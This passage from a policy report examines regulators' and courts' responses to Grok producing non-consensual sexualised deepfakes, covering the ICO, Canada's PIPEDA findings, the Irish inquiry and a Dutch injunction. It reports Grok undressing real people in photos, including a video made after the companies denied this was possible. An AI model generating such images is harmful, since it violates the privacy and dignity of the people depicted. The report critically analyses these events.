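Britain's main publication since the joint statement was a progress report. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) named them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All ten develop foundation models, large general-purpose AI models that companies build into other products.

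The reported changes are clearer information about how the companies use people's data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher checks on safeguards. None of them specifically concerns images of real people. Accounts of the report also do not separate changes the companies have made from those they have only promised, so it's hard to tell how much has changed for users. The ICO says it is monitoring progress.

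The ICO set up the programme in 2025 and chose companies partly for their use of higher-risk training data, the material from which a model learns. That focus may explain the omission of images, even though Stability AI is best known for an image generator and several of the other nine companies offer one. The joint statement, by contrast, is about what people can make with a finished system.

Better handling of training data would have done little for most of the people in the Grok images. A user who wants to undress a colleague supplies her photograph or finds it on X, and the tool can edit it even if she never appeared in the training data. Stronger rights against the developer would not remove the picture from a social network either. Tougher checks on safeguards could help if they covered what users can do with uploaded photographs, but none of the reported commitments includes this.

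The ICO originally selected eleven companies, including xAI. According to Stan, it paused its supervision of xAI when it opened a formal investigation into Grok, and that investigation was still under way in October. The list of companies that made changes therefore omits the one most closely linked to the problem. Pausing supervision was reasonable, but the omission makes the October report poor evidence of how the ICO deals with sexualised images.

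The ICO also published its expectations for developers. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists four of them. Developers must identify a lawful ground for training on personal data, be meaningfully transparent, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk". The last three roughly match the signatories' principles on transparency, removal and safeguards, but the ICO's list includes lawful grounds instead of the signatories' principle on children. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, a comparison with EU guidance from October 2026, counts five topics in the ICO's expectations, again including lawful grounds, transparency and individual rights.

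British data protection law binds the developers, and the expectations are the ICO's account of how to comply with it. Stan reported that the ICO believes current training practices still make it difficult for developers to comply with the law, and that it is raising the problem with the government. The ten companies' commitments are therefore a sign of progress, but not a finding that the companies comply.

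There is also little reason to credit the joint statement with these changes. The programme was about a year old when the ICO signed, and the ICO's *Millions of UK AI users* (2026), dated 22 January, had already reported changes to generative AI products by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Microsoft and Meta are also on the October list, so the two announcements may partly overlap.

More specific rules could still come. The ICO plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Linkomies's *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*. It also plans new guidance on data protection by design, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. That guidance would be the natural place to explain what an image editor should refuse to do. Nigeria's binding rules on privacy by design are too general to settle that question. In Britain, Ofcom has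 issued the more detailed measures on intimate images, under online-safety law.

### Guidance on pictures of real people

Nigeria's binding texts do not mention deepfakes, and the guidance that covers pictures of real people is mostly advice. Spain's January guide predates the joint statement and comes from an authority that did not sign it. Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man issued advice alongside the joint statement. It supports the principle on children, but it is for the public and places no new duties on the companies that make AI image tools.

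The Philippine warning of August 2026 against using real people's faces without a lawful ground is firmer. It interprets an existing law and creates no new offence, and it concerns a requirement that the four principles omit. It may still be more useful than the joint statement to a company that sells an image generator, because a lawyer can check for a lawful ground before launch, whereas it is much harder to check whether safeguards are "robust".

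## Canada's completed investigation of X and xAI

On 11 June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that X Corp. and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), by letting Grok make sexualised deepfakes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the decision as PIPEDA Findings #2026-004. Dufresne found two breaches: the companies did not have valid consent from the people in the pictures, and a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The companies disagreed and refused to suspend the image generator, which was his most important recommendation but one he had no power to enforce.

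The findings are much stronger evidence than an announcement because the Office had written answers from both companies and details of their internal risk assessments. However, the Office still depended heavily on what the companies told it. The rest of its material came from public sources, and the findings don't describe any tests of Grok by the Office's staff.

### From two complaints to one report

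Dufresne was already investigating X Corp. when the Grok images spread. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, that case began in February 2025 after a complaint and was about X's use of Canadians' personal information to train AI models. In January 2026, he widened it and opened the xAI case.

PIPEDA allows the commissioner to start a complaint himself, so no victim had to come forward. This probably helped, since few people would want to be named in an official file about a fake nude image of themselves. The Office dates both Grok complaints to 15 January, so the investigation predates the joint statement. The legal reasoning in the findings rests on PIPEDA, Canadian court decisions and the Office's earlier guidance.

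There were two complaints because two companies run Grok in Canada. X Corp. provides the social network and the chatbot inside it. xAI develops Grok and operates the @Grok account and the separate app and website. The companies share a parent, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. The Office assessed each company separately but reached the same conclusions about both, so it wrote a single report to save time. The investigation took just under five months.

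In January the Office said its investigation would examine deepfakes "including explicit content", but by June it had limited the scope to sexualised deepfakes because of their particular risks. It therefore made no finding about other fakes, such as a picture of someone taking a bribe. The June findings also do not settle the older question of AI training.

Both companies are registered in the United States, so the Office had to show that Canadian law applied to them. PIPEDA applies to a foreign company that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. X Corp. told the Office that it had about 8.8 million daily users there in April 2025, and xAI reported about 1.3 million in February 2026. Both figures count only users from whom the company can earn money. Both companies have paying Canadian subscribers, apply their terms of service to Canadians, and move personal information between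 Canada and the United States. The Office added that an online business can have such a connection without a physical presence in Canada, citing *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*, a court case about a foreign website.

The law protects the people in the pictures even if they don't use X or Grok. A Canadian who has never opened an account on either service may still appear in a friend's post, and the companies then handle her information too.

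### Consent and an ordinary holiday photo

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Winnipeg posts a photo of herself on a beach for her friends and family. A stranger replies, tags @Grok and asks for a sexualised version, which @Grok posts under the original.

PIPEDA requires a person's knowledge and consent before a company collects, uses or discloses her personal information. Grok seems to do all three within a few seconds when it takes in her photo, alters it and publishes the new version. The new picture is also her personal information, even though the body in it is invented.

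PIPEDA sometimes lets a company infer consent from the circumstances if the use is routine and harmless. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had already published guidelines that generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. The Office found that sexualised deepfakes meet all three conditions.

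The Office treated the pictures as sensitive because information about someone's sex life usually is, and because the images disclose "deeply personal" physical and behavioural characteristics. This is the least tidy part of the argument, since an invented body discloses nothing true about the woman in Winnipeg. But the conclusion seems right, because people who see the picture will connect it with her and may not know or care which parts are real. The Office could have relied on the other two conditions alone.

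Her expectations are easy to establish. The findings give nearly the same example, a vacation photo shared with friends and family, and note that people post pictures for reasons unrelated to sexual images. She would not expect a stranger to use the companies' tool on her photo and spread the result. She may not have posted the photo herself, and if her employer had put it on its website, she would have had even less reason to expect this.

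The Office listed the harms as damage to her reputation, psychological harm and financial loss, including lost job opportunities and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

Express consent was therefore necessary, and she never gave it. Accepting X's terms when she opened her account would probably not count, because under section 6.1 of PIPEDA consent is valid only if she could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what she was agreeing to. A general privacy policy is unlikely to have told her that strangers could request fake nude images of her. Both companies also told the Office that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people in deepfakes. The Office concluded that they had contravened PIPEDA's consent principle.

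The same reasoning could extend beyond sexualised images. If the stranger had instead asked @Grok to put a silly hat on her, the picture would not have been sensitive and the risk of harm would have been small. But she might not have expected that edit either, and under the guidelines an unexpected use can be enough to require express consent. The Office did not decide this point. Deciding it might have put much ordinary image editing on X in doubt, which may be a practical reason for limiting the case to sexualised images.

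### Who is responsible, the user or the company?

The companies' main defence was that they did not use the woman's photo themselves. They argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. X Corp. said that when a user instructs @Grok to make an image, the user initiates and determines any collection, use or disclosure of personal information. xAI similarly said that the individual user makes the image.

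The companies also argued that they did not need consent because users make these images for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. They were probably relying on two exemptions in section 4 of the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 2000). One covers individuals who handle information for personal or domestic purposes, and the other covers organisations that handle it for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes.

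The Office replied that PIPEDA covers organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activity, which both companies do, and quoted their privacy policies in support. Under xAI's policy, the company may collect users' images and prompts and Grok's answers, which can include other people's personal information. X Corp.'s policy covers users' posts and their interactions with other people's content. Although users supply the photo and the request, the companies collect both, and they built, deployed and host the tool that processes them.

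The wording of the exemptions also supports the Office's position, although the Office did not analyse them in detail. The personal exemption covers only individuals, so it does not protect X Corp. The artistic exemption can protect a company, but only if the company handles the information solely for artistic purposes. X Corp. earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and xAI from subscriptions and from charging developers for access to Grok. Even if the stranger in the example considered his request art, either company would find it difficult to claim that art was its own sole purpose.

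The companies have a point about control. Neither chose the woman in Winnipeg or asked for the picture, and it would be strange to hold the maker of a paint program responsible for everything people draw with it. But a traditional paint program runs on the customer's computer and sends nothing back, while @Grok produces the picture on the company's systems and publishes it from an account that xAI operates. This argument for holding the companies responsible works well for Grok, but it would be much weaker against a company that releases an image model for people to download and run themselves, because that company may never receive the photos.

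Dufresne told reporters that Bill C-16, a proposed law to criminalise sexual deepfakes, was "part of the solution" (Bryant, *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*). But he argued that criminal law is reactive, because it can punish a user only after he has posted an image, whereas a change to the tool could stop anyone from making it.

### Would a reasonable person find it appropriate?

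PIPEDA also limits what a company may do with personal information at all. Under subsection 5(3), the purpose must be one that "a reasonable person would consider" appropriate in the circumstances. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applied four factors that the Federal Court had set out in *Turner v. Telus Communications Inc.*

The Office first repeated its earlier conclusion on sensitivity, then considered whether the companies had a genuine business interest. Both companies said they had never intended Grok to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The Office accepted that offering an image generator and editor is a legitimate business, but did not accept that the companies' interest extends to one that allows non-consensual sexualised deepfakes.

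The next factor was whether the companies could have achieved the same thing with less intrusion, at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits. The Office found that they could have, by building in robust safeguards before launch. It gave no cost figures and said only that such safeguards could "likely" have prevented the images. The finding has some support, because the companies introduced new blocks within weeks of the scandal and kept the product running, so at least some protection was affordable. But the abuse continued after those blocks, so it is less certain that a complete solution was available when Grok Imagine launched in July 2025.

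The last factor was proportionality, which means weighing the loss of privacy against the benefits. The Office noted that some people might agree to a sexualised picture of themselves, and that the companies' terms did not seem to prohibit consensual ones. (xAI's acceptable use policy does ban "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner", so the terms are not entirely clear.) In an earlier case about pornographic websites, the Office had decided that a site needs rigorous measures to make sure everyone shown has agreed, and X and Grok had no such measures.

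The Office admitted that checking consent may be impractical on a social network or a chatbot open to anyone, but it held that practical difficulties do not reduce a company's duties, particularly when the company's own design choices created them. If the companies could not check consent, they should have used effective safeguards to keep Grok from making the images.

For a general-purpose tool, requiring consent comes close to banning sexualised images of real people. xAI cannot tell whether the person pictured has agreed, so the only reliable way to respect a refusal is to turn down every request, including one from a woman who wants such a picture of herself. In the Canadian findings, unlike in the joint statement, the need for safeguards follows largely from the need for consent, which gives a regulator a firmer legal basis for demanding them.

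The Office concluded that the harm significantly outweighed the benefits and that the companies had also contravened subsection 5(3).

### What the risk assessments missed

Much of the evidence on safeguards came from the companies' privacy impact assessments. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, Grok's earlier image model, but did not add its replacement, Grok Imagine, to the assessment until March 2026. That was eight months after Grok Imagine launched and more than two months after the scandal began.

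X Corp. included an "Incident Response Protocol" in the updated version but did not specify what it involved. The company also wrote that the December events were evidence that the protocol worked. The Office disagreed, and the scale of the abuse makes X Corp.'s conclusion hard to understand.

xAI had assessed Grok in general, without looking separately at the @Grok account. It told the Office that this was unnecessary because @Grok was only another way to reach existing services and involved no new processing of data. The Office accepted the part about processing but not the conclusion. Unlike the separate app, @Grok posts its pictures publicly, and most of the reported abuse involved @Grok. An assessment that asks only what data a system processes will miss that difference.

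xAI had in fact foreseen that someone could use its model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its safeguards, its answer was to limit the number of requests from people who had not logged in. Malicious users would then tend to have accounts, which xAI could block. That might work against a few persistent offenders. It was little use on X, where anyone who tags @Grok already has an account. xAI had not considered that a large number of people might do this at once, and it rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

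The companies had other protections before December. xAI filtered requests and results, and compared images with lists of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. These lists are good at finding copies of known images, but a newly generated image will not be on them. X Corp. had content policies, a reporting system and procedures for removing posts, but these mostly took effect after someone had posted an image.

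None of this amounted to a separate offence of failing to assess the risks. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release accompanying the findings, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Dufresne asked for a new legal duty to carry out impact assessments for high-risk activities. Nigeria already has such a duty. The Grok case suggests that its effect may be limited, because xAI wrote an assessment that identified the right danger but rated it too low.

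### Few figures from the companies

The Office asked both companies to estimate how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had made of adults and of children. X Corp. answered that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery in response to reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the separate app and website.

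The figure of 126 mainly measures how many reports led to a removal, so it is a poor measure of how many Canadians were affected. It leaves out posts that nobody in Canada reported, even if they showed a Canadian, as well as images that X found through its own searches and anything that users made privately or shared elsewhere. It also does not separate children from adults.

xAI's answer is more worrying than a high number would have been. A company that cannot count these images has trouble knowing whether its safeguards work, and so does the regulator. The Office took no position on the total. It concluded only that such images had been present on the companies' platforms, which the companies did not deny.

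The companies said they acted quickly after 28 December, when X Corp. started its crisis protocol. They searched for and removed violating images and took action against the users responsible. X Corp. also reported some accounts to the police, retrained its safety staff and issued stricter internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January. In March, X Corp. told the Office that these steps and xAI's January restrictions had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok".

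The Office considered this insufficient for two reasons. The companies took more than ten days to introduce the first technical restrictions, while Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. X Corp. also did not explain what number it had halved, so the fall could have been from 200 violations a week to 100 or from 200,000 to 100,000. xAI supplied no comparable measurement for its separate app and website.

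The reduction is X Corp.'s own claim, in a category that X Corp. defined, although Bryant's article reports it as fact. Dufresne did not think the reduction was enough, even if true, and told reporters that the number had to fall to "almost zero, if not zero".

### What the companies accepted and refused

Before publishing, the Office sent the companies its preliminary findings and five recommendations. They disagreed with the findings but accepted four of the recommendations.

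| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused as "not warranted" |
| Develop a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image generators and other new products | Six months | Accepted; the companies say they already have such processes and will report on improvements |
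| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards, with statistics on how well they work | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular, proactive monitoring for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users, and on better audits, impact assessments and tests before release | Three months | Accepted |

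The companies also promised quarterly reports, with statistics and supporting evidence, on the safeguards, the handling of complaints and the removal of images.

X and xAI argued that suspension was unnecessary because they had recently added more protections. xAI said Grok had become better at recognising and rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing, and at detecting images of minors. It said it had stopped people without a paid subscription from generating pictures and videos in the Imagine tab of its separate service, and had limited what they could make in the chat tab. It also said it was checking social media for violating content and testing a system that would give more weight to the context of a request.

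The Office called these measures encouraging but said that the companies had not shown that the measures were effective. It noted that the companies described them in terms of future improvement, saying that the safeguards "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems and that xAI "aims to improve" prevention over time.

The Office therefore classed the matter as "well-founded" but not resolved. "Well-founded" means that the complaint was justified and the companies had broken the law. The Office did not call the matter resolved because it was not satisfied that they had fixed the problem. Dufresne told a news conference that xAI was still violating the law, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

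The news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada listed the companies' commitments but did not mention the recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine or their refusal. Dufresne's (2026) prepared remarks, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, also left these out, although he did say that the safeguards should have been in place "at the outset". Someone reading only these two documents could reasonably think that the companies had agreed to everything. The refusal is in the full findings, and Dufresne discussed it openly when reporters asked questions.

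### Why Dufresne could not enforce the findings

According to Bryant, Dufresne said of the suspension, "I can't force them to do it." Under PIPEDA, the commissioner can investigate, publish his findings and make recommendations, but he cannot order a company to change or switch off a product, or fine it for breaking the law.

Dufresne can apply to the Federal Court. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's guide for complainants, an application can follow once the commissioner has issued a final report. Section 14 of PIPEDA (Department of Justice Canada, 2000) gives a complainant one year to apply, or longer if the court allows it. The court can hear matters including consent and subsection 5(3). Because Dufresne started the complaints himself, the normal deadline for a case about Grok would be around 11 June 2027.

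A court could issue the binding order that he cannot, but he described this route as "lengthy" and "expensive", and said that some cases go all the way to the Supreme Court. Image generators change much faster than that. xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine after about seven months, so a judge could easily end up ruling on a tool that is no longer in use.

Dufresne also argued more broadly that a company that faces neither a fine nor an order has less reason to spend money on privacy before launch, and may even have a reason not to. This is plausible, but the case is mixed evidence for it. The companies cooperated with the investigation and accepted four of the five recommendations without any threat of a fine from him, though bad publicity and investigations by regulators with stronger powers may have helped. They refused the only recommendation that would have required them to withdraw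 the product immediately, so voluntary compliance seems to have worked only until it became costly.

### New powers for a different regulator

The Canadian government has proposed most of the powers that Dufresne asked for, but would give them to a new digital safety regulator instead of him. On 10 June, the day before he published the findings, it introduced a bill on social media and AI chatbots that would create the regulator and let it issue orders and fines. On 15 June it introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and make the same regulator responsible for privacy.

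In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*, Dufresne (2026) welcomed the bill's stronger enforcement powers and compulsory impact assessments. He also noted, without objecting, that his office would lose its responsibility for the private sector. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the campaign group OpenMedia objects that the cabinet would appoint the new commission, and that the commission would report to the minister for AI, whose job includes attracting investment in the technology. The concern is reasonable in a case like Grok's, where the regulator might have to order a large AI company to withdraw a popular product.

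Rijo (2026) explains in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the maximum penalty would be 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is higher. For certain offences it would rise to 25 million dollars or 5% of global revenue, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Both are much larger than Nigeria's fixed maximum. Under such a law, a regulator that had reached Dufresne's conclusions could have ordered the companies to suspend Grok Imagine and fined them if they refused.

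The bill had reached second reading by late July, but members had not yet debated it, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026). In mid-September, Rijo reported that it still needed committee review, a Senate vote and royal assent, and that two earlier attempts to replace PIPEDA, in 2020 and 2022, had failed. Even if the bill passes, Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) projects that it will not take effect until about 2030. Until then, Canada's privacy regulator will have to rely on persuasion and the Federal Court.

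### Since June

The first progress report on warnings and assessments was due around 11 September 2026, and the first quarterly report at about the same time. The companies agreed to send these reports to the Office but did not promise to publish them, and none appears to be public. There is also no sign of a court application, which could mean that the companies are meeting their commitments or that Dufresne is waiting for better evidence before he decides.

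The next two deadlines fall around 11 December 2026, six months after the findings. By then, the companies should have shown the Office that they have a formal process for assessing new products and that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes themselves. The annual audit will probably be more informative because it should contain the first independent statistics on how often Grok's safeguards fail.

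## Open data protection cases in the UK, Ireland and elsewhere

The British and Irish data protection authorities can each order a company to change a product and impose a large fine, powers that Philippe Dufresne lacks in Canada. Both opened formal investigations of Grok in February 2026, shortly before the joint statement, but neither appears to have reached a decision by early December. The courts have moved faster. In March a Dutch foundation won an order against xAI and X, partly on data protection grounds, and in June a British MP sued xAI in London.

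### The ICO's two investigations

The ICO contacted X and xAI shortly before xAI limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. According to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (7 January 2026), the ICO asked the companies what they were doing to comply with UK data protection law and protect people's rights. It said it would review their response and then "quickly assess" whether to take further action.

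On 3 February, the ICO (2026) announced formal investigations of X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the Irish company that provides X in the UK and the EU, and X.AI LLC, xAI's legal name at the time. Investigating both makes it harder for either company to blame the other, and covers Grok's separate app and website as well as the version inside X.

The ICO's first question is whether the companies used personal data "lawfully, fairly and transparently", as required by the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a man in Leeds asks Grok for a bikini picture of a colleague, the companies need one of the legal grounds listed in Article 6 to act lawfully. Without the colleague's consent, they would probably have to rely on their legitimate interests, which her rights can override. Fairness depends largely on whether she would reasonably expect this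 use of her photo and how badly it affects her. Transparency depends on what the companies told her, which may be nothing if she has never used Grok.

The second question is whether the companies built appropriate safeguards into Grok's design and deployment. The ICO plans to examine their "technical design choices", so they may still have broken the law by launching Grok without protection, even though xAI added blocks in January.

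The law firm RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026) adds a third question, whether the companies identified and reduced the risks of making synthetic images of real people. The ICO had listed this among the duties of every company that develops or uses such systems, and described these images as an example of "high-risk processing". It has therefore already taken a position on the law, but has not yet decided whether X or xAI broke it.

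William Malcolm, who later spoke for the ICO on the joint statement, said that people, especially children, can suffer "immediate and significant harm" when they lose control of their data like this. That description covers a woman whose picture strangers have altered, even if she can't show that she lost a job or a friend over it. But loss of control may not be enough to win compensation in a private claim. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to award damages for loss of control alone under an older data protection act.

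Malcolm's promise on 23 February to "take action to protect the public" repeated, almost word for word, what he had already said about this investigation, though it sounded like a response to the joint statement.

### What the ICO can do, and where the case stands

The ICO can demand information, inspect a company's practices, order changes through an enforcement notice and impose fines. An enforcement notice is the most relevant power here because it could require the companies to do what Dufresne could only recommend, such as suspending an image tool until it is safe. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

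The ICO first has to gather evidence from both companies and decide whether it is sufficient. If it is, the companies can respond before the ICO makes a final decision. The ICO also said it would work with Ofcom, which is investigating X under online-safety law, and with authorities abroad.

According to RPC, the investigations were still open in March. They were also open in October, when the ICO reported on its supervision of other AI developers. On 20 November, Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters story, still described Grok as under regulatory investigation in several countries. The ICO said at the start that it would not comment while it investigated, so its silence since then does not mean the case has stalled.

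### Ireland's inquiry on behalf of the EU

Ireland's data protection authority opened its inquiry two weeks after the ICO. The Data Protection Commission (2026) notified XIUC on 16 February and announced the inquiry the next day. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle called the inquiry "large-scale" and said the authority had been in contact with XIUC since the first media reports some weeks earlier.

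Ireland leads because XIUC is an Irish company with its offices in Dublin. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. That lead authority investigates for everyone in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A woman in Lisbon can still complain to the Portuguese authority, but Ireland would normally lead the case against XIUC.

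The Data Protection Commission named four articles of the GDPR:

| Article | What it requires | What it could mean for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Basic principles, including fairness, transparency and accuracy | Whether people could expect this use of their photos, and whether a realistic fake can count as accurate |
| 6 | A legal ground for each use of personal data | Whether XIUC had any ground for altering a stranger's picture |
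| 25 | Data protection by design and by default | Whether XIUC built in protection before launch |
| 35 | An impact assessment before high-risk processing | Whether XIUC studied the dangers in advance, and how well |

Article 35 may be the easiest to check, because compliance depends on whether XIUC had an adequate assessment before it launched the feature. The other three involve more judgement. XIUC could argue under Article 25, for example, that determined users got round its filters, much as X and xAI told the Canadian regulator.

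Unlike the British investigations, the inquiry concerns only XIUC and images created and published with Grok "within the X platform". *Collateral Damage*, a May 2026 article by the campaign group Privacy International, describes it as an investigation into whether xAI processed data lawfully, but the Irish announcement does not name xAI. Pictures that people made in Grok's separate app and never posted on X may therefore be outside the inquiry. Other EU authorities could have more freedom to act on those pictures, because a company without a main establishment in the EU has no lead authority there.

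### From an Irish inquiry to a fine

Once the Irish authority has gathered evidence and heard from XIUC, the GDPR requires it to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects an objection and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a decision that binds the Irish authority. The Irish authority then adopts the final decision. XIUC could appeal to the Irish courts. If it does not, a court still has to confirm any fine.

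This procedure lets authorities that did not sign the joint statement influence the outcome. Spain's AEPD, for example, could object to an Irish draft decision it considered too lenient.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 5 and 6, and up to €10 million or 2% for breaches of Articles 25 and 35. EU law generally counts the turnover of the whole corporate group, so the revenue of SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, could raise the limit considerably. The actual fine would depend on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the company did to reduce the harm.

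No draft or final decision on the images appears to be public. More recent news about the Irish authority and X concerns a different problem. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, published on 17 November, relays a POLITICO report that X was training AI models on information that Grok Bot, an AI agent, had gathered about other people. The Irish authority called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had paused the practice.

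The episode shows that the authority can sometimes get X to change something without a formal decision, though it is not evidence about the images inquiry. Pausing the use of some training data is probably a smaller loss for X than withdrawing a popular image editor, so the companies may be harder to persuade on the images.

### Italy's earlier warnings

Italy's authority, another signatory, set out its position before the joint statement and before Britain or Ireland had opened a case. According to Privacy International, it adopted a measure in December 2025 that requires anyone who makes a deepfake to have a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and to meet one of the conditions in Article 9. In January it warned that Grok's images could involve serious breaches of the GDPR and even crimes, especially where they showed minors. The warning was not a ban or a finding against xAI.

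Article 9 would make a case against an image generator much simpler if it applied. It protects especially sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or sex life, and a company cannot use such data merely because it has a legitimate interest. For a commercial tool, the only realistic condition would usually be the explicit consent of the person shown. However, it is unclear whether an invented nude body counts as information about that person's sex life. The Canadian regulator accepted a similar argument about sensitivity, but under a different law. Ireland did not name Article 9 in its announcement, though it left room to add other articles.

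Privacy International also names the UK, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines as countries whose governments opened investigations, demanded that content be removed or temporarily blocked Grok. This is weak evidence of action by signatories of the joint statement. Privacy International does not specify which of these very different measures each country took, other parts of a government may have acted instead of its data protection authority, and Japan's authority did not sign the statement.

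### How a Dutch foundation won an order

The strongest European result so far came from a court case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse. Ramsha Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), Offlimits wrote to xAI, X Corp. and XIUC on 4 February, demanding that they stop generating and distributing images of undressed people without their consent. It received no reply at first and applied for an urgent hearing on 19 February, before the joint statement. The judge, E.A. Messer, ruled on 26 March.

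Ireland's role as lead authority did not prevent Offlimits from suing in the Netherlands, because that role applies to data protection authorities and not to courts. The GDPR lets people sue a company in the country where they live. Dutch law also allows a foundation to sue on behalf of a group, and in a public-interest case such as this one, Offlimits did not have to name the victims of the fake nude images. Victims did not have to be named in the Canadian case either.

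In the case, Offlimits relied on data protection law only for images of real people. It relied on general Dutch tort law for child sexual abuse material, because an AI-generated image may show a child who does not exist, and there may then be no identifiable person and no personal data. Data protection law is therefore an incomplete tool against such material, even though the signatories of the joint statement were particularly concerned about children.

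xAI and X told the court that they shared Offlimits' aims and had already dealt with the problem. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted such images of real, identifiable people. They cited safeguards introduced on 4 and 20 January.

Three days later, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok produced it without checking whether he had agreed. The companies did not dispute that this involved his personal data, and Messer provisionally concluded that the video breached the man's rights under the GDPR.

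Messer also identified weaknesses in the companies' case. They said it was impossible to make child sexual abuse material with Grok, but also that a complete guarantee was technically impossible. The measures they described did not seem to cover the standalone app. They repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok refused them, but only in the version inside X. They had not tested prompts that mentioned the ages of minors, because such testing is illegal. Any developer faces this restriction, but a company should not claim to be certain that a safeguard works if it cannot test it.

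One video was enough for the Amsterdam District Court because the companies had denied that such images were possible at all, and because an urgent case requires less proof than a full trial. The court only had to decide whether there was good reason to doubt the companies' assurances, so it did not need to know how often Grok's safeguards fail or how many people were affected.

### The scope of the Dutch ban

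Messer prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which the tool partly or wholly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. A second ban covers material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. X Corp. and XIUC may not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaking the bans, though for X Corp. this applies only to the first. All three companies must confirm in writing that they have complied and explain how.

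Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. Valentina Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, mentions a single cap of €10 million, but the judgment sets a separate cap for each company. The total could therefore reach €30 million if all three companies failed to comply for 100 days.

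Offlimits (2026) argued that the order prevents Grok from offering the feature anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The order does not impose a worldwide ban, but xAI cannot comply just by blocking Dutch users. A user in Brazil could upload a photo of a woman from Utrecht, and Messer wrote that the damage occurs in the Netherlands even if X helps to distribute such images elsewhere. Unless xAI can work out where everyone in a photo lives, its safest option is to refuse such edits of real people everywhere.

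The companies also argued that users make the images and merely "use Grok as a tool". The Amsterdam District Court did not decide whether xAI was liable for the images. Messer reasoned that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to stop the images whether or not it is also liable. This avoids the question of liability, which is the hardest in these cases, and makes the ruling less useful to someone who wants compensation.

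Jahangir links the ruling to the *Russmedia* judgment of 2 December 2025, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated an online marketplace as jointly responsible for personal data in a user's advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. That judgment should make it harder for X to argue that data protection law concerns only its users, especially where an account run by xAI publishes the image.

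The Dutch order is temporary, and a court could rule differently after a full trial. No appeal is known. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026), another Reuters story, described the ruling as one of the first in which a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for such tools.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

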